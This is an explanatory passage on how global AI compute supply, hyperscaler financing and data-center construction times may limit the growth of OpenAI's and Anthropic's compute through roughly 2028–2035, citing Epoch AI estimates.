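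Over several years, the world's supply of AI compute becomes the limit on growth. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, they would reach about 80% within five years. If the total grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach that share in three years, near the end of 2028. After that, growth of 4x a year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

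It isn't clear that money will run short before then. An August 2026 analysis of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In June, though, Epoch had projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend more on borrowing or cash reserves.

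Longer construction times could also slow growth, because investors prefer to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Epoch thought this could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

OpenAI's spending shows no sign of that slowdown so far. Epoch based its estimate on growth of 2.2x a year, but OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projected OpenAI's compute from the company's own spending forecasts and found that growth would stay close to the past trend until about 2028, then slow.
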